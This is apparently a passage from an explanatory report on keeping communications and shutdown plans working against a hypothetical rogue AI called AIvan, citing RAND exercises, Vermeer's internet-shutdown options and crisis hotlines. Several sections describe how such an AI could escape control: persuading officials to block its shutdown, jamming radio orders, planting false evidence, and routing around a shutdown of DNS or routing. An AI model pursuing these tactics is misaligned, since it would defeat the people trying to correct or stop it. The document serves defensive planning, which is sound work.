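With five guards, the shared argument makes AIvan about 1,000 times more likely to succeed. Guards beyond the third hardly help, because the risk can't fall below 1%. Nobody knows the real figure for a superintelligence, and it could be much higher. People who have the same training, read the same news and ask the same chatbot for advice are likely to fall for the same things.

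Alice can lower it by choosing guards with different backgrounds and loyalties, keeping them apart, and not letting any AI system talk to them. She can also limit their job to checking that each order has a valid signature, so they don't have to weigh arguments about whether the order is wise. AIvan then has to influence whoever signs the orders, so Alice has fewer people to protect from it.

Guards can also report an approach. If half of those who refuse tell someone, AIvan gets caught on the first guard 45% of the time. This is an advantage of using people, since a computer may reject a thousand wrong passwords without alerting anyone.

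However, if everyone must consent and each guard is unavailable 5% of the time, all five are available only 77% of the time. Requiring any three of the five raises the chance that enough are available to 99.9%, but it also raises AIvan's chance of getting enough shares from 0.001% to 0.9% if the guards decide independently.

The rule can help AIvan if it wants to prevent something. Suppose five officials must all agree before anyone shuts AIvan down. AIvan then needs to sway only one of them, and if it has a 10% chance with each, it has a 41% chance of blocking the shutdown. If any three officials can order the shutdown, AIvan has to sway three to block it, and its chance falls to 0.9%. An organisation should therefore require many signatures to release a dangerous system but only a few to stop one, although a low threshold also makes false alarms more likely.

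### Ways around the network

Alice and Bob need the pad before they need to send the message, so a courier can deliver it in advance. This is safer than having him carry the message itself, which a thief could read. If someone robs him, or the seal on the package looks wrong, Alice and Bob throw the pad away and no message has been exposed.

They can also send two pads with two couriers by different routes, and add the pads together digit by digit. AIvan then has to copy both. If each courier has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are compromised is 1 in 10,000.

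A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. Compressed telephone-quality speech can take as little as 2,400 bits per second, so one card can hold enough pad to encrypt over a century of continuous talk. Alice and Bob should destroy each part of the pad after using it, or someone who later steals a card could decrypt recordings of the old calls.

The encrypted message still needs a way to travel. The figures below are typical ones.

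| Method | Capacity | Delay | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier with a 1 TB card | 93 megabits per second, averaged over a 24-hour trip | A day | Theft, bribery, copying on the way, closed borders |
| Face-to-face meeting | About 150 words a minute | Travel time | A hidden microphone or a phone in the room |
| Privately owned fibre line | Gigabits per second | Thousandths of a second | A cut cable, compromised equipment at the ends |
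| Shortwave radio | 75–9,600 bits per second | Under a second, plus the time to send | Jamming, poor atmospheric conditions |
| High-orbit satellite | Megabits per second | A quarter of a second each way | Jamming, compromised ground stations or modems |

Meeting in person is the only method in the table that needs no machine. It also establishes whether Bob is who he claims to be, which a familiar voice on the phone no longer does. But a government can't manage a national emergency by relying on in-person meetings.

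Shortwave radio reflects off the upper atmosphere and can cross an ocean without passing through any equipment on the way. Intelligence services have used it for decades to read out strings of digits to agents abroad, who decode them with a one-time pad. Everyone can hear the broadcast, but AIvan can't tell who is listening, so the receiver gets a kind of anonymity that is very hard to get on the internet. The sender isn't anonymous, because direction finders can locate a transmitter.

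Satellites avoid local cables but depend on equipment on the ground. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers broke into the network that managed the American company Viasat's satellite internet service. They didn't harm the satellite, but they sent commands that wiped the memory of tens of thousands of modems across Europe.

Several of these methods together are much harder to defeat than any one of them. If AIvan has an independent 20% chance of blocking each of three methods on a given day, it has a 0.8% chance of blocking all three. But it is difficult to make the methods independent. If a radio, a satellite terminal and a fibre line all plug into the same laptop, for example, AIvan could block all three by compromising that laptop.

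### Crisis lines between governments

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The next year the two countries set up a hotline, which carried text because leaders might misunderstand each other if they spoke.

The main line of the Washington–Moscow hotline was a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link as backup. The two countries encrypted messages with one-time pads on punched tape. Each delivered its tapes through its embassy in the other's capital, so neither had to trust the cable or reveal a secret cipher to the other. Encryption couldn't keep the line working, however. A Danish bulldozer driver once cut the cable by accident, and a Finnish farmer ploughed it up. The two governments later added satellite links.

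The hotline connected only two countries. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a system called CATALINK for the leaders of all nuclear states. Each leader would have a very simple device for sending short text messages. The network could use several kinds of link so that it keeps working when ordinary communications fail. The design would be public, and each government could check it.

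A device that only sends text can have far less software than a phone, so there is less for AIvan to exploit and less for suspicious governments to inspect. Each government would still have to check that the finished device matched the design. A secure line also proves only who sent a message. If Washington told Beijing that a rogue AI had launched an attack from American servers, Beijing would know the message came from Washington, but not whether to believe it.

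### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND has tested how officials might handle a crisis of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

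In the first half, a cyberattack had hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second half took place a week later, when the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

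The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had attacked, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so a hostile AI that could plant false evidence, or block a truthful denial from Beijing, might gain more than it would from further damage to the power grid.

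The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted to shut down dangerous machines, but they doubted that the government could do this, didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first, and would have needed the cooperation of many companies, some of them foreign. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since an infected machine might not respond to a shutdown command.

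In all four runs, the players proposed responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society. Players in only one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they couldn't rely on the usual ways of reaching them. Players in every run wanted a back channel to China, which they thought the government should set up before a crisis.

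Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The exercises show what such people ask for when surprised, which is what Smith and colleagues set out to learn. They can't show whether any of the responses would have worked, because nobody played the AI and the second half was the same whatever the players had decided in the first. The players also knew from the scenario that the attacker was an AI, which might be the hardest thing to establish in reality.

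RAND's July 2025 study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that governments have no common framework for analysing or responding to an AI that escapes human control.

### Switching off the internet

If a rogue AI spreads and coordinates over the internet, an obvious response is to switch the internet off. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three ways the United States might do this alone and at short notice.

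- **Routing.** The largest carriers could all stop announcing which addresses they can reach, which would make most of the internet unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at the same time, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Names.** Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of the system that turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in allied countries. If all the servers stopped, saved copies would keep many names working at first, but most lookups would probably fail after a day.
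- **Physical connections.** More than 1,500 exchange points link networks to each other, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would keep working.

Iran could cut off its population because one state-owned company ran the main gateway. The global internet has no such gateway.

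Shutting down the domain name system is the most feasible of the three options and probably the worst. It would disconnect hospitals, banks and the officials trying to coordinate a response, but the AI might stay connected. A capable AI could store the numeric addresses that people can't remember and use them without looking up names. Shutting down routing has a similar weakness, because the AI might set up new routes through machines it already controls.

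Even a complete internet shutdown would only contain the AI, which would still be running on every machine it had reached. People would have to find and clean those machines without the internet. Vermeer also considers releasing specialised AI programs to hunt down the rogue one. They would need a network to spread, so he suggests using them before shutting down the internet. He thinks they are more likely to work than his other options, but they don't exist yet, and people might lose control of them too.

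The most extreme option he examines is exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with a strong enough electromagnetic pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Other nuclear states would mistake this for the start of a nuclear war unless someone could convince them otherwise over a crisis line that still worked.

Vermeer expects a sudden shutdown of the internet to cause massive economic harm. It would disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control, industrial equipment and some military functions, as well as efforts to restore the internet itself. In October 2021 a mistake during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet. The same failure disabled many of the tools that its engineers would have used to fix it, so the company had to send people to the data centres in person. Getting that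 one company back online took about six hours, even though everyone else's phones and networks were working normally.

Letting machines shut themselves down reduces the need for communication in a crisis, because the shutdown doesn't have to wait for an official to get through on the phone. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", in which an AI system monitors its agents' reasoning. A powerful AI runs on many computers at once, so it can't be stopped by unplugging one machine. But an automatic shutdown works only on machines that the company still controls, and an attacker who learns what triggers it can use it to take the company's services offline.

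For everything else, people would have to agree on a plan beforehand. Suppose a government wants to be able to reach 200 power stations, carriers and data centres by shortwave radio. Couriers bring each site its own pad, so a stolen one exposes only that site. An order of 100 characters, with a 16-byte tag to prove it is genuine, takes about 12 seconds to send at 75 bits per second. Sending a different order to every site takes 41 minutes. If the sites already hold sealed instructions, the order can be as short as "plan 7", and all 200 can receive it in about ten minutes.

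The plan also has to cover what a site should do if it receives no message. By jamming the radio, AIvan can prevent a shutdown if the site's instructions are to carry on without a message, or cause one if they are to disconnect. A data centre that trains AI models can probably be disconnected by mistake for a day without serious harm, but a hospital's power supply can't. If no message arrives, the data centre should therefore disconnect and the power supply should carry on.
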